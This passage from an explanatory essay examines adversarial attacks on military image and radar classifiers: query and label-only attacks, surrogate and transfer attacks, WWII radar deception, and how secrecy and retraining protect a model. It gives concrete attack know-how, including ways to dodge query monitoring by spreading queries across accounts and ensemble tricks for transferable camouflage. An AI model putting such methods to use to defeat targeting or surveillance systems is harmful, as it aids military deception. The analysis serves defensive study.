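Newer methods change many pixels at once. The simple classifier from the previous section shows why this helps. It multiplied 10,000 pixels by weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker who knew all the signs could lower its score by 3. If the signs are the same within each block of 10 by 10 pixels, brightening a whole block by 0.03 moves the score up or down by 0.03, and the direction reveals the sign of all 100 weights in the block. The attacker can therefore find every sign with 101 queries, one for the original picture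 and one for each of the 100 blocks, and then lower the score by the full 3. Real networks are less regular, but neighbouring pixels do tend to affect the score in similar ways.

Suya and colleagues report that many attacks of this kind find adversarial examples in fewer than 100 queries when the model returns the scores for all categories. These attacks are "untargeted", meaning that any wrong label counts as success. Making a model give one particular wrong label is harder. In their own experiments on such attacks, they allowed up to 100,000 queries, with only the top category's score available.

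A model that returns only the chosen label reveals less. In the simple example, brightening or darkening one block might lower the score from 1.5 to 1.47, but the label would still be "truck". So the attacker takes a second picture that the model already gets wrong, with a score of perhaps −1.5, and blends it with the first. If the attacker halves the interval between them ten times, always keeping the half in which the label changes, the blend's score ends up within 0.003 of the point where "truck" flips to something else. From there, changing a block flips the label if it moves the score by 0.03 toward that point. Finding all hundred signs takes 110 queries instead of 101.

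On a real network this takes far more queries, because the boundary between labels curves and the attacker has to repeat the search from each new point. But withholding scores may protect a model less than its owner hopes. Suya and colleagues took a strong attack that uses every category's score and adapted it to use only the top one. A label-only attack, which used no scores, mostly did better than the adapted attack.

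Label-only attacks also need that starting picture. HEART's *How to Simulate Black Box Attacks*, a guide for people who test models, describes a label-only attack on ten overhead pictures that found no starting picture for seven of them. The settings allowed only one random try per picture, so the result doesn't show what an attacker with more tries could do. A second attack added a simulated laser beam to the pictures and reduced the number the model classified correctly from eight to five.

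### Watching for repeated queries

An attacker's queries can be detected because they resemble one another. In the 6,144-query method, thousands of pictures each differ from the same photograph in a single value. The service's operator can store a short fingerprint of every picture, designed so that similar pictures get similar fingerprints, and flag a customer who submits too many near-copies.

Such a check should catch the crude method easily. It is less likely to catch an attack that needs fewer than 100 queries and changes large blocks, because the threshold can't be too low when honest customers also send near-copies, such as successive frames of a video or ten attempts at the same photograph. An attacker can also spread the crude method's 6,144 queries over a hundred accounts, about 61 each, unless the operator compares pictures across accounts. Fees and daily limits also slow the attacker.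 At a thousand queries a day, one step of the crude method takes about six days, while the attack that needs fewer than 100 queries can be finished in a morning.

Attackers also have to satisfy several requirements at once. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, compared query attacks by whether the altered picture survives compression, evades automatic detection and escapes human notice, and found that the leading methods tend to do well on one of these but sacrifice the others. They present their own method, which blurs the estimated gradients and uses a surrogate model, as a better compromise.

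Most of this is beside the point for a military classifier that takes no pictures from outsiders.

### Ninety-five encounters

Suya and colleagues call this situation "no interactive access". Their example is a malware writer who cannot test a program on the victim's scanner. The crew of a striped truck is slightly better off, because it may see whether a drone attacks. Could an army collect enough of these observations to replace the queries?

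Suppose that it tries two paint patterns, and that drones attack trucks with one pattern in 40 per cent of encounters and trucks with the other in 60 per cent. Nobody on the ground knows these rates. They have to be estimated from a limited number of encounters, in which chance plays a large part. The usual approximation for the number needed per pattern is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 95.

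The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size if it does exist. So the army needs about 190 encounters in total to compare two patterns, and about 95 of them end in an attack. If the true rates are 45 and 55 per cent, it needs about 390 encounters per pattern, or 780 in total.

Anyone running a query attack this way would need a new paint job for every query and would have to watch each one in 95 encounters. An efficient attack with 100 queries would take 9,500 encounters. The crude method would take more than half a million for its first step, and even then the differences between its patterns would be far too small to detect.

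Human decisions also make it harder to infer from attacks what the software detects. Say the software flags a plain truck in 80 per cent of encounters and a striped one in 40 per cent. The operator attacks half of the flagged trucks, and also spots and attacks a fifth of those the software misses. Plain trucks are then attacked in 44 per cent of encounters (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2) and striped ones in 32 per cent. The stripes halve the detection rate, but the deceiver sees a difference of only 12 percentage points in attacks. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 253 encounters per pattern, compared with about 20 if the deceiver could see the software's flags.

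The calculation also assumes that the deceiver notices every encounter, including those in which the drone flies on. Often the deceiver will know only whether a truck was hit or came home. If a drone comes across a truck on one trip in ten, rates of 40 and 60 per cent per encounter become 4 and 6 per cent per trip, and the comparison takes roughly 1,860 trips per pattern. Trucks in one convoy also share the same drone, weather and operator, so five trucks don't count as five independent observations. If the observer retrains the software halfway through, the first half of the results applies to a program no longer in use.

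An army can still learn this way whether a pattern works very well. If the stripes had cut attacks from 80 per cent of encounters to 20 per cent, about seven encounters per pattern might have been enough to show the difference, although the approximation is rough for such small numbers. Crews on a dangerous road probably won't wait for statistical significance anyway. However, they cannot refine a pattern in thousands of small steps.

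The British did so much better with so few observations because they could learn from decrypts what the Germans believed, and not just from craters what the Germans had done. The nearest modern equivalent would be to intercept a drone's video with the software's boxes drawn on it. In the example above, that would cut the number of encounters from 253 to 20, but the enemy still couldn't choose each picture.

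### Products for sale, captured drones and public services

An army that buys its drones on the open market has to assume that the enemy can buy one too. The enemy can then put the drone on a bench, hold pictures in front of its camera and record what it does, with nobody counting or comparing the queries. If the software processes 30 frames a second, 6,144 queries take less than three and a half minutes, and 100,000 take about 56 minutes.

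Encryption does not prevent query attacks. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that hides the model's parameters. The attacker can still query the model almost without limit. Whoever captures a drone in working order can do the same without breaking its encryption, because the drone still has to respond to its camera's images.

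Testing on the bench has its own difficulties. A picture on a screen differs somewhat from what a camera sees outdoors, and small changes may disappear in the camera's noise, so the attacker may have to repeat queries or make larger changes. The classifier's output may also be hard to obtain. A drone that marks objects on the operator's display gives at least label-only output, if the attacker also has the control station. If the drone shows nothing and only steers towards its target, the output is harder to infer, and the software may not start until someone has launched the drone. A patient engineer can probably get around many of these obstacles.

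Exported weapons carry a similar risk, but more people are involved. Every customer has soldiers who operate the system and technicians who maintain it, and the enemy needs only one of them, or one lost system. The exporter can supply foreign customers with a different model, so that an enemy who queries the export version learns less about the domestic one. But the exporter must then maintain two models, and allies may ask why theirs is different.

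In the last case, the military classifier shares its origins with a public service, as when developers adapt a commercial model for military pictures. The enemy can query the public version, within the service's limits and where its operator can see the queries, but the answers only describe the public model. Once the developers have trained their copy further on military pictures and changed its categories, a pattern that fools the original may not fool the copy, and the enemy cannot find out whether it does by sending the public version more queries.

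## Testing on a substitute: captured radars, one's own interpreters and transfer attacks

In May 1944 British scientists needed to know what a German radar operator would see if bombers dropped foil over the Channel in a certain pattern. They had aircraft fly the pattern towards captured German radars on cliffs above the Firth of Forth in Scotland, because a rehearsal off the French coast would have revealed the plan.

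### Two fleets made of foil

The foil was meant to look like two invasion fleets on the night of 5 June, while the real fleet sailed for Normandy. Operation Taxable simulated a fleet heading for Cap d'Antifer, near Le Havre, and Operation Glimmer simulated one heading for the coast near Boulogne. Robert Cockburn, who led countermeasures work at TRE, based the foil pattern on the limits of the Seetakt, the German radar for detecting ships.

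The Seetakt's pulses lasted about 3 microseconds. When two objects lie one behind the other, their echoes merge if the objects are closer together than half the length of the pulse in space:

*c*τ/2 = 300,000,000 × 0.000003 / 2 = 450 metres.

Cockburn's team assumed that the radar could not separate echoes within 520 yards (about 475 metres) of each other along the line of flight. It was much less precise from side to side, because at ten miles its beam was more than two miles wide. Clouds of foil could therefore be 520 yards apart along the line of flight and two miles apart across the front, and still merge into one solid echo. Bombers flying three miles a minute and dropping twelve bundles a minute left one every 440 yards, close enough for the echoes to merge.

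The echo also had to move like ships. The bombers flew long loops, two and a half minutes towards France and two minutes and ten seconds back, so each loop was a mile closer to the coast than the last. With the turns, a loop took about seven minutes, which made the false fleet approach at seven or eight knots. Below the foil, small launches towed balloons containing radar reflectors and sent false echoes back to the radars of German patrol aircraft.

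The Scottish trials probably took place at Gin Head, near North Berwick. The station dates from 1943, according to *Tantallon, Gin Head, Admiralty Signals Establishment Extension*, an entry in Canmore, Scotland's record of historic sites. Its staff tested naval radars, including captured German ones, and tried out radio countermeasures before D-Day. Brown's *Radar in Scotland* lists a wartime report on countermeasure trials at Tantallon between January and May 1944.

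The foil worked against all three types of German radar on the cliffs. But the operators knew to expect a false fleet, so they were poor judges of whether it looked real. Cockburn therefore had eight bombers fly the pattern towards a British radar at Flamborough Head, in Yorkshire, without warning its crew. The set was the closest British equivalent to the Giant Würzburg, a larger version of the radar from Bruneval. The crew reported a convoy bigger than any they had seen before.

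### What the rehearsals left open

The Germans responded to Glimmer that night by issuing an invasion alert for the coast between Calais and Dunkirk and sending torpedo boats to look for the fleet. At 10:15 the next morning, about six hours after the bombers had gone home, a Luftwaffe headquarters was still recording the ships off Calais and Dunkirk as unconfirmed.

Taxable used the same method and left no clear trace in the German records. The crews saw some searchlights and occasional gunfire. Rough seas had interfered with the equipment on the launches. There may also have been few operators to deceive, because after weeks of Allied air attacks only nine radar stations were working between one and four in the morning. A trial in Scotland could show what foil looks like on a Seetakt's screen, but not how many Seetakts would be switched on that night.

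Critics of the plan asked what would happen if German aircraft flew out and found an empty sea. Cockburn replied that once a headquarters had drawn an arrow on its map, a pilot's report from a dark night would not easily remove it. He was roughly right about Glimmer, but his answer was a guess about German staff officers, and neither a captured radar nor a British radar crew could test it.

Camouflage officers could rehearse more cheaply by having an aircraft photograph their own site and asking their own interpreters what they saw. Like the crew at Flamborough Head, the interpreters must not know what to expect. An interpreter who has heard that the picture contains a gun battery will mark every suspicious shadow. It helps to mix in pictures of similar woods without guns. If the interpreters mark a battery in 12 of 20 pictures that contain one and in 11 of 20 that do not, they are more or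 less guessing, and the camouflage is good.

A few failures to find the battery prove little. If each interpreter has a 26 per cent chance of spotting it, the chance that ten in a row miss it is

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so an officer who has seen ten of them fail can't rule out that one enemy interpreter in four would succeed. Enemy interpreters may also have something that the officer's colleagues lack, such as last month's picture of the same wood. The American analysts who watched Pokhran worked mainly from changes between pictures, and a test with a single photograph says nothing about those.

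### Building a substitute for a classifier

An attacker who can neither copy nor query a classifier can build a surrogate and rehearse on that. Say an army wants to paint a pattern on its trucks to fool the detector in an enemy drone. It collects pictures of trucks and of other things on the road, from about the height at which the drones fly, and labels them. Then it trains a network on the pictures, or adapts a public one. It has every parameter of this surrogate, so it can calculate a pattern with the white-box method. With *f*<sub>s</sub> for the surrogate, *y* for the true label and *L* for the loss, it looks for

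δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that makes *L*(*f*<sub>s</sub>(*x* + δ), *y*) largest.

The last step is to paint the trucks and send them out. The attack succeeds if the real classifier, *f*<sub>t</sub>, also gets *x* + δ* wrong. The calculation didn't use *f*<sub>t</sub>, so the army has to hope that the two models make the same mistakes.

How much they must have in common is easy to work out for the simple classifier used earlier, which multiplies 10,000 pixels by weights of +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows every sign can lower its score by 3 by moving each pixel by 0.03. Now suppose that the attacker takes the signs from a surrogate, and that a fraction *a* of them agree with the real ones. Those pixels push the score down, and the others push it up. The total shift is

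3 × *a* − 3 × (1 − *a*) = 3(2*a* − 1).

With 60 per cent agreement, 6,000 pixels lower the "truck" score and 4,000 raise it, for a net fall of 0.6. If the score started at 1.5, the classifier's confidence in "truck" falls only from 82 per cent to 71. At 50 per cent agreement the effect vanishes, apart from the tiny shift that random noise would also cause. Below 50 per cent, the pattern makes the truck easier to recognise.

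The attacker needs 75 per cent agreement to bring the score down to zero. With only 60 per cent, the attacker could still do it by making the pattern two and a half times as strong, so that each pixel moves by 0.075. That may be acceptable on the roof of a truck, where the pattern doesn't have to be invisible. Strengthening the pattern won't work for a surrogate with 51 per cent agreement, because each pixel would have to move by 0.75, three quarters of the full range.

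### Why separately trained models make the same mistakes

Two teams that have never met can end up with similar weights, because the weights depend on the pictures. Suppose that the simple classifier gives a pixel a positive weight if it is brighter on average in pictures of trucks than in other pictures. Each team has a limited number of pictures, so chance affects its averages. If the true difference in brightness at each pixel is as large as the typical chance error, a team gets the sign right 84 per cent of the time. Two teams with separate collections then agree on a pixel if both are right or both are wrong:

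0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73.

That is enough for a shift of about 1.4. If both teams collect four times as many pictures, the chance error halves. Each team then gets about 98 per cent of the signs right, they agree on 96 per cent, and the shift rises to 2.7. The attacker can do this without the other team's pictures, as long as it has pictures of the same kind.

More pictures do not help the attacker if they differ in kind from those the enemy trained on. If the enemy trained on trucks in snow and the attacker has pictures of trucks in summer fields, a pixel that is brighter in one set may be darker in the other. A larger collection then only makes the attacker more confident in the wrong signs for such pixels.

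Real networks have far more complicated rules, but colours and textures that help one network often help another. Developers also tend to start from the same few public networks, which gives the attacker a good first guess. Suya and colleagues point out that even when the models are similar, the attack has to find weaknesses general enough to carry over.

Attackers can look for more general weaknesses by shifting or resizing the picture at random while they calculate the pattern, so that it cannot depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. They can also smooth the gradients, disturb the features that a network computes in its middle layers, or calculate a pattern against several surrogates at once. In the simple example, an attacker might have 25 surrogates that each agree with the real classifier on 60 per cent of the signs, with independent errors. Taking a majority vote on each pixel would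 get 85 per cent of the signs right and increase the shift from 0.6 to 2.1. In practice the gain is smaller, because surrogates trained on the same pictures get many of the same pixels wrong.

An attacker can also hold one of the networks back and test the finished pattern on it. This network serves the same purpose as the radar crew at Flamborough Head. Most published studies of transfer do essentially this, and the results depend heavily on how similar the held-back network is to the others.

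### Norwegian frigates

Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment calculated patterns to make classifiers mistake frigates for civilian ships (*Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, 2020). All their pictures came from one website for ship enthusiasts. They trained seven classifiers from the ResNet family, with 18 to 101 layers. Four learned to tell frigates from cruise ships, using 3,600 pictures, and three learned to tell military from civilian ships in general, using 93,000.

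The team marked an area on each frigate by hand and trained another network, a generator, to fill it with a pattern. The experiment was entirely digital and in greyscale, but the team blurred the pattern's edges and made it slightly transparent to imitate paint. When they filled the same area with a checkerboard or pieces of cruise ships, the classifiers still confidently labelled the frigates "military", so covering part of the ship did not alone explain the results that followed.

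The team calculated one pattern using the 18-layer classifier for frigates and cruise ships, and it fooled that classifier on five of six test pictures. It fooled the 34-layer classifier, which had the same training pictures, on one of six. The three classifiers trained on the larger collection were not affected.

Transfer worked slightly better in the other direction. A pattern calculated on the 18-layer classifier trained on the larger collection fooled the 18-layer classifier for frigates and cruise ships on one of six pictures. Løkken and colleagues suspect that this is because the larger collection contained the smaller one. If so, an attacker should collect more widely than the observer did. But contrary to their expectation, the same pattern affected the 50-layer classifier trained on the small collection more than the one trained on the large collection. They call the results "somewhat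 inconclusive".

Six pictures are too few to say much more, because a pattern that fools a classifier on 39 per cent of all frigates would still fail on all six about once in twenty tries. Both patterns calculated on a single classifier came out striped, but the team did not test ordinary stripes as a control, so nobody can tell from the experiment how much of the effect required calculation.

Finally, the team calculated a pattern against four classifiers at once, with the more modest aim of lowering their confidence. Each of the four then labelled at least two of the six frigates as civilian. This is a white-box result, because the team tested the pattern only on the four classifiers used to calculate it. Lower confidence may also work against the frigate, since an uncertain classification is a good reason to have a human check it.

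### One pattern for eight radar classifiers

Studies of radar images have found much larger transfer effects. *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* describes a 2022 attempt to calculate one pattern that would work on any picture and on networks the attacker knew nothing about. The test used eight networks trained on MSTAR, a public set of radar pictures of ten vehicles, including tanks, personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. A single pattern that changed brightness by at most 16/255 of its range fooled the networks on 64.6 per cent of pictures on average.

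The study also compares a calculated pattern with random noise. At the second weakest of four strengths, the pattern fooled the networks on 62 per cent of pictures on average, and noise on 27 per cent. The results varied widely between networks. Noise had no effect on AConvNet, a small network designed for radar pictures, while the pattern fooled it 38 per cent of the time. ShuffleNetV2, a network designed to need little computing power, failed on 73 per cent of pictures with noise and on 77 per cent with the pattern. At the greatest strength the noise did slightly better. Anyone who tested only ShuffleNetV2, without the noise, could have thought the attack was highly effective when the network was just fragile.

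A deceiver would care even more about which vehicles the pattern disguised. At the strength in the comparison above, it fooled the networks on 95 per cent of pictures of the 2S1, a self-propelled gun, but on only 18 per cent of pictures of the T-72 tank. Most of that 18 per cent came from one network, which got every T-72 wrong, while three of the eight never got one wrong. The pattern did worse on the T-72 because it tended to push pictures towards a few labels, above all the BMP-2 armoured vehicle and the T-72 itself. A pattern that makes other vehicles look like T-72s is of little use for hiding a T-72 and would suit a decoy better.

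Making an unknown network give a label of the attacker's choice is harder still. *Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack on Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR) Image Recognition (2025)*, which describes itself as the first study of this problem for radar pictures, also used MSTAR. The researchers calculated patterns on a surrogate, AMS-CNN, a network for radar pictures that classified 98 per cent of the test pictures correctly. They then tried the patterns on six other networks. Against one of these, AlexNet, the standard step-by-step method produced the chosen label in 14.9 per cent of cases, and a new method did so in 17.9 per cent.

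Those figures are less impressive than they look, because the standard method drove many pictures towards one label, the BRDM-2 scout car. A pattern that turned every picture into a BRDM-2 would score 11 per cent by chance if the attacker's intended labels were spread evenly over the nine wrong ones. The new method spread its answers more evenly. It adds a term to the loss that pulls the network's output for the altered picture towards its output for a blend of that picture with a piece of the original, and away from its outputs for unrelated pictures. Momentum and smoothed gradients, two well-known techniques from work on ordinary photographs, hardly helped. Random resizing helped, though less than the new term.

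### From pixels to pieces of metal

Both radar attacks are digital, and digital attacks are harder to reproduce physically for radar than for photographs. The patterns change pixels all over the picture, while a vehicle fills only a few hundred of the 16,384 pixels in a typical MSTAR crop. To reproduce the changes outside the vehicle, the deceiver would have to alter the radar echo from the surrounding ground, one small square at a time.

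Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* that a real object brightens neighbouring pixels together. The radar computes each picture from returning waves, and the signal from a strong reflector spreads into the pixels around it. They therefore simulated scatterers, each with a position, size and shape that a metal object could have, and used the imaging formula to compute the pixels.

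Peng and colleagues tested eight kinds of network trained on MSTAR. On average, one such scatterer fooled them in 53.7 per cent of cases, and three fooled them in 87.2 per cent. The method therefore works on many networks, but these averages don't measure whether one set of scatterers would fool a network the attacker has never seen. Training a network on pictures with scatterers improved its accuracy under this attack by more than 40 points on average. Training on ordinary pixel patterns gave almost no protection, so pixel patterns are a poor substitute for metal in a defender's training too.

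Nobody in the study put metal on a vehicle, where a reflector would have to be positioned to within a few millimetres to cancel an echo. MSTAR's radar worked at a wavelength of about 3 centimetres. Moving a reflector 8 millimetres closer to the radar shortens the round trip by 16 millimetres, about half a wavelength, so an echo that used to add to the vehicle's own now cancels part of it. A deceiver can easily add a bright spot, as the RAND team did in its simulation with corner reflectors, but a moving truck is unlikely to hold a reflector precisely enough to darken a chosen spot.

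### Ten vehicles, seen again

The most serious criticism of many transfer studies is that they train the surrogate and the victim on the same pictures. In the 2025 radar study, the surrogate and all its victims were trained on the same 2,741 MSTAR pictures. The attacker lacked the victim's parameters but had everything that shaped them except the architecture and the randomness of training. An enemy is unlikely to have the same access to a secret military collection.

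MSTAR makes this worse because its pictures are so uniform. In the version used in the 2022 study, all the T-72 pictures show a single tank, serial number 132. The networks trained on pictures taken from 17 degrees above the horizon, and the testers used pictures taken from 15 degrees. If the pictures of each vehicle also show the same piece of ground, two networks can both learn to recognise the ground, and so share a weakness that no network trained on real reconnaissance would have.

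The 2022 study partly answers this. Its attack needs no access to the victim's training data and uses SARSIM, a set of simulated radar pictures, evidently to train the surrogates. SARSIM has a different list of vehicles from MSTAR, including a Toyota and a Peugeot. The patterns still fooled the MSTAR networks far more often than noise did, so some weaknesses carry over between separate collections. However, SARSIM uses the same two angles as MSTAR, which an attacker in wartime would have to guess.

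In the Norwegian results, by contrast, almost nothing carried over from the small collection to the large one, although every picture came from the same website. RAND also ran a kind of transfer test when it took an audio disturbance calculated against a transcription program and tried it on a speaker-recognition program. Little carried over, perhaps because the two programs did different jobs. An attacker who guesses the observer's categories wrongly has a milder version of the same problem.

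### Closed commercial models

Researchers can get closer to the attacker's real situation by testing patterns on commercial models that describe or classify pictures. The companies keep the parameters secret and say little about the training data, so researchers can't deliberately match the surrogate to the victim. Patterns calculated on public models have fooled some of these closed models and failed on others.

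Such tests are better evidence of the risk to a military system developed from a public model than to one that was not. Commercial models and the public models used as surrogates both learn largely from photographs on the web. Their pictures are different but of the same kind, like the two teams' pictures of trucks in the simple example. Researchers usually upload the altered file directly, so these tests are digital too.

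If a military developer starts with a public network and trains it further on pictures from its drones, the attacker can start with the same network, collect pictures of similar roads and may end up with quite a good surrogate. If the developer trains only on its own radar pictures, the attacker can use only MSTAR, simulations and whatever the attacker's own radars can record.

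## How much secrecy and frequent updates protect a classifier

An attacker with a surrogate model does worse than one with a stolen copy of the real model, but possibly not by much. For a 2022 RAND report, Zhang and colleagues tried the same attack with five levels of knowledge about the model.

### Five levels of knowledge

The team used CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 colour pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cars and dogs, each only 32 by 32 pixels. The defender's classifier correctly labelled 73 per cent of unaltered pictures. For each attack, the team used the fast gradient sign method to alter 10,000 pictures that the classifier had not been trained on. An attacker without the parameters had to calculate the changes on a surrogate.

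| What the attacker knew | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| Training data and architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers) | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Complete secrecy reduced the loss of accuracy by ten percentage points. An attacker who had stolen the model could lower the classifier's accuracy by 65 points, and one who knew nothing about the model could still lower it by 55. A classifier that is right 18 per cent of the time is not much use, since random guessing among the ten categories would be right 10 per cent of the time.

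To see whether the last result was a fluke, the team repeated the test with a surrogate trained on blurred pictures, as if the attacker had used a different camera. The classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 18 to 20 per cent.

### What lies behind the ten points

The attacker in the bottom row had an easier task than a real one would. He lacked the defender's training pictures, but his own apparently came from the same collection, and the team suspects that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that he could train a model nearly identical to the real one. His guess at the architecture was also only slightly wrong. In the main text, the defender's network has 64 hidden layers and the attacker's has 32, but according to a note, the network is a simple one with three layers. The 64 and 32 are probably the numbers of filters within a layer. If so, the attacker's network was the right kind but half as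 wide.

The strength of the attack matters too, and the team does not report it. Take the simple classifier from earlier sections, which gives a truck a score of 1.5. A thief who moves each pixel by 0.03 lowers the score by 3. An attacker whose surrogate has 80 per cent of the signs right lowers it by

3 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 1.8.

Both attackers change the label "truck" to something else, so an experiment at this strength would show no difference between them and could make secrecy look worthless. At 60 per cent of the strength, the thief lowers the score by 1.8 and the other attacker by only 1.08. Only the thief now succeeds, so secrecy does give some protection.

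All this suggests that secrecy may be worth more than ten points when the two sides have really different pictures. The Norwegian frigate experiment supports this, since hardly anything carried over from its small collection of pictures to its large one. But the attacks on CIFAR-10 were digital and changed every pixel, which nobody can do to a truck on a road. RAND's Jeep trial showed that even an attacker with complete knowledge may achieve little outdoors, and in such cases secrecy adds hardly any protection.

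The ten-point figure is not a reliable estimate for a military system. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon repeat the measurement on the models it uses.

### Retraining on the same pictures

The second row of the table is better evidence about updates than about secrecy. The attacker in that row trained his own copy of the model with the same pictures and architecture as the defender. The two models differed only in the random numbers used to start training. An owner who retrains a model from scratch on the same pictures produces the same kind of difference between the old model and the new one.

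Suppose someone steals a classifier and the owner retrains it the next day. The new parameters may be very different from those in the stolen copy, but a pattern calculated on that copy should still lower the new model's score to about 10 per cent, compared with 8 per cent if the owner had not retrained it.

Developers usually have some new pictures to add by the time they retrain, but a small addition changes the classifier little. Suppose the owner of the simple classifier has 10,000 pictures and adds 500 of the same kind. The sign of each weight depends on whether trucks are, on average, brighter or darker than everything else at that pixel, and the old pictures count twenty times as much as the new ones in that average. The sign changes only if the difference in the new pictures is opposite to the old difference and more than twenty times as large. That will happen at pixels where the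 old difference was close to zero, but rarely elsewhere.

Developers also often save time by starting the new model's training from the old parameters. This probably leaves the new model even closer to the stolen one than the copy in RAND's experiment was.

### Updates that do disturb a deception

The most direct remedy is to train the model on the deception itself. After corner reflectors lowered the score of RAND's radar detector, this training restored it almost completely. Each simulated reflector was only a foot wide, but corner reflectors send radar waves straight back, so its echo could be as strong as that of a 500-square-metre object.

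The retrained detector could handle one reflector in the centre of each vehicle, but the team did not test it against reflectors in other places or against larger ones, which they expected could hide a scene completely. They did search every position in a few pictures, and found that three reflectors worked best close together near a single vehicle. A deceiver who suspects that the observer has retrained could try a similar arrangement next.

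An owner can also alter pictures before the classifier receives them. Zhang and colleagues took this to an extreme by shuffling the pixels of every picture in a way that an attacker would struggle to reproduce. This made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model. But accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 20 per cent, because networks of this type recognise objects by small local patterns, such as edges and corners, which shuffling breaks up.

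The same dependence on local patterns explains why shuffling works. A real network has to learn different local patterns from the shuffled pictures, so an attack calculated on ordinary pictures no longer matches what the network has learned. Shuffling would not protect the simple classifier, which multiplies each pixel by its own weight and ignores the neighbours. Training would give each pixel the same weight in its new position, so an attacker could keep brightening and darkening the same parts of the truck. Even for a real network, the protection lasts only while the shuffling stays secret, and a thief who copies the whole program from a drone gets the shuffling with it.

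Milder changes, such as examining each picture at several sizes, have smaller drawbacks. The blurring experiment suggests that a slight difference in sharpness is not enough by itself, at least against digital attacks. Adding a different sensor protects the classifier much more, but no army can buy and install the equipment in a few days.

### Spare models

Zhang and colleagues also tested a defence against model theft. The owner splits the training pictures into several parts, trains a separate model on each, puts one into service and keeps the others in reserve. If someone steals the model in service, the owner replaces it with a reserve model, and the thief is left with a surrogate of a model no longer in use.

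The drawback is that each model learns from fewer pictures. With three models, each trained on a third of the data, accuracy was between 10 and 12 per cent under an attack by someone who knew nothing about them. A single model trained on all the data kept 18 per cent under the same attack, but would keep only 8 per cent if it were stolen. Using three models therefore loses the owner six to eight points from the start, in exchange for two to four points more after a theft.

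Write *q* for the probability of a theft, and take 11 per cent as the accuracy of a shelved model. The shelf is worth having if

11 > 8*q* + 18(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be above 0.7. The team likewise recommends shelving only to owners who think theft very likely.

The team's table suggests that an owner would do better to train two models on all the pictures and keep one back as a spare. Until a theft, the model in service has the full 18 per cent. Afterwards the thief is in the position of the attacker in the second row, and the spare should keep about 10 per cent. If the spare also has a different architecture, the third row applies, and it may keep about 16 per cent. The team did not test such spares, and the difference between its two architectures may have been peculiar to this small network. But if the figures hold even roughly, splitting the data loses more than it gains.

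Either kind of spare helps only if the owner knows about the theft, and the KH-11 manual case shows that the owner may not know.

### A missed truck triggers no update

Zhang and colleagues write that an adversarial attack works only once if the defender discovers it, because retraining on a known example is easy. Discovery is hard when the attack hides something, because the observer sees, for example, a picture of an empty road, and nobody has a reason to look at it again.

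Suppose that software finds nothing in 10,000 pictures a day, that five of them contain a disguised truck, and that analysts re-examine a random 1 per cent. They will come across a disguised truck once every twenty days on average. Over those twenty days there are 100 such pictures, and the chance that the analysts see none of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Even when they see one, they may take it for an ordinary mistake, since every detector misses some trucks. They might need to see several similar cases before suspecting the paint.

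Showing decoys helps the observer improve, whereas hiding real objects does not. A human reviews each false alarm, and every decoy the reviewer exposes becomes a new, correctly labeled training picture.

The RAND team expects software updates to take hours, developing a countermeasure days to weeks, and training personnel weeks. They give no figure for how long it takes to notice the attack, calling the time "highly variable" and dependent on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. A deception lasts for the sum of these periods. Cutting the update from 180 days to six shortens the deception's life from 185 days to 11 if analysts notice it after five days, but only from 380 to 206 if they need 200 days to notice.

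With a disguise as conspicuous as the zebra stripes, a photograph taken by a passer-by may be enough to start the retraining.

### Six months or six days

The best-documented figures for military updates come from Project AMMO, a US Navy programme that began as a way to find mines and keeps recognition software for underwater drones up to date. According to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*, an exercise in autumn 2023 showed a 97 per cent reduction in the time needed to update a model, from six months to a few days. The six months that Schuyler Moore imagined for the tyres on Russian bombers was thus close to what at least one American programme had needed.

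Domino Data Lab, the programme's main software supplier, claims that retraining takes six days instead of 12 months, and delivery to the drones six days instead of six months. The delivery figures agree with the Navy's 97 per cent, but the retraining figures are a vendor's claim about its own product.

The Navy also retrains these models for reasons other than deception. Latent AI, another supplier, quotes an official of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, who explained that the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii and that enemies change their tactics. *Arize Ai — AMMO*, an entry in the unit's public catalogue, describes a tool that monitors models in use and groups their data so that developers can identify new targets faster. Such a tool could help the Navy notice a deception and respond to it faster, though it can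 only group data that the sensors have recorded and the drone has brought home.

Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) describes the programme's expansion beyond mines. In May 2026, while clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $100 million. According to Reuters' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026), the software can teach underwater drones to identify new types of mine within days. The Navy needs examples of a new type before that training can start, so if Iran lays a mine that the drones do not recognise, somebody has to find one by other means first.

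### Maven, Ukraine and the thirty-day rule

Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, uses classifiers to search drone and satellite pictures. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that the team refined its algorithm six times in about eight days on its first deployment. Jack Shanahan, the general in charge, told reporters that the algorithm needed refining because the new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or animals that had not appeared in the training videos, according to International Business Times. This was a prototype that a small team was watching closely, so its pace is weak evidence of how often a mature system with many more users would be updated.

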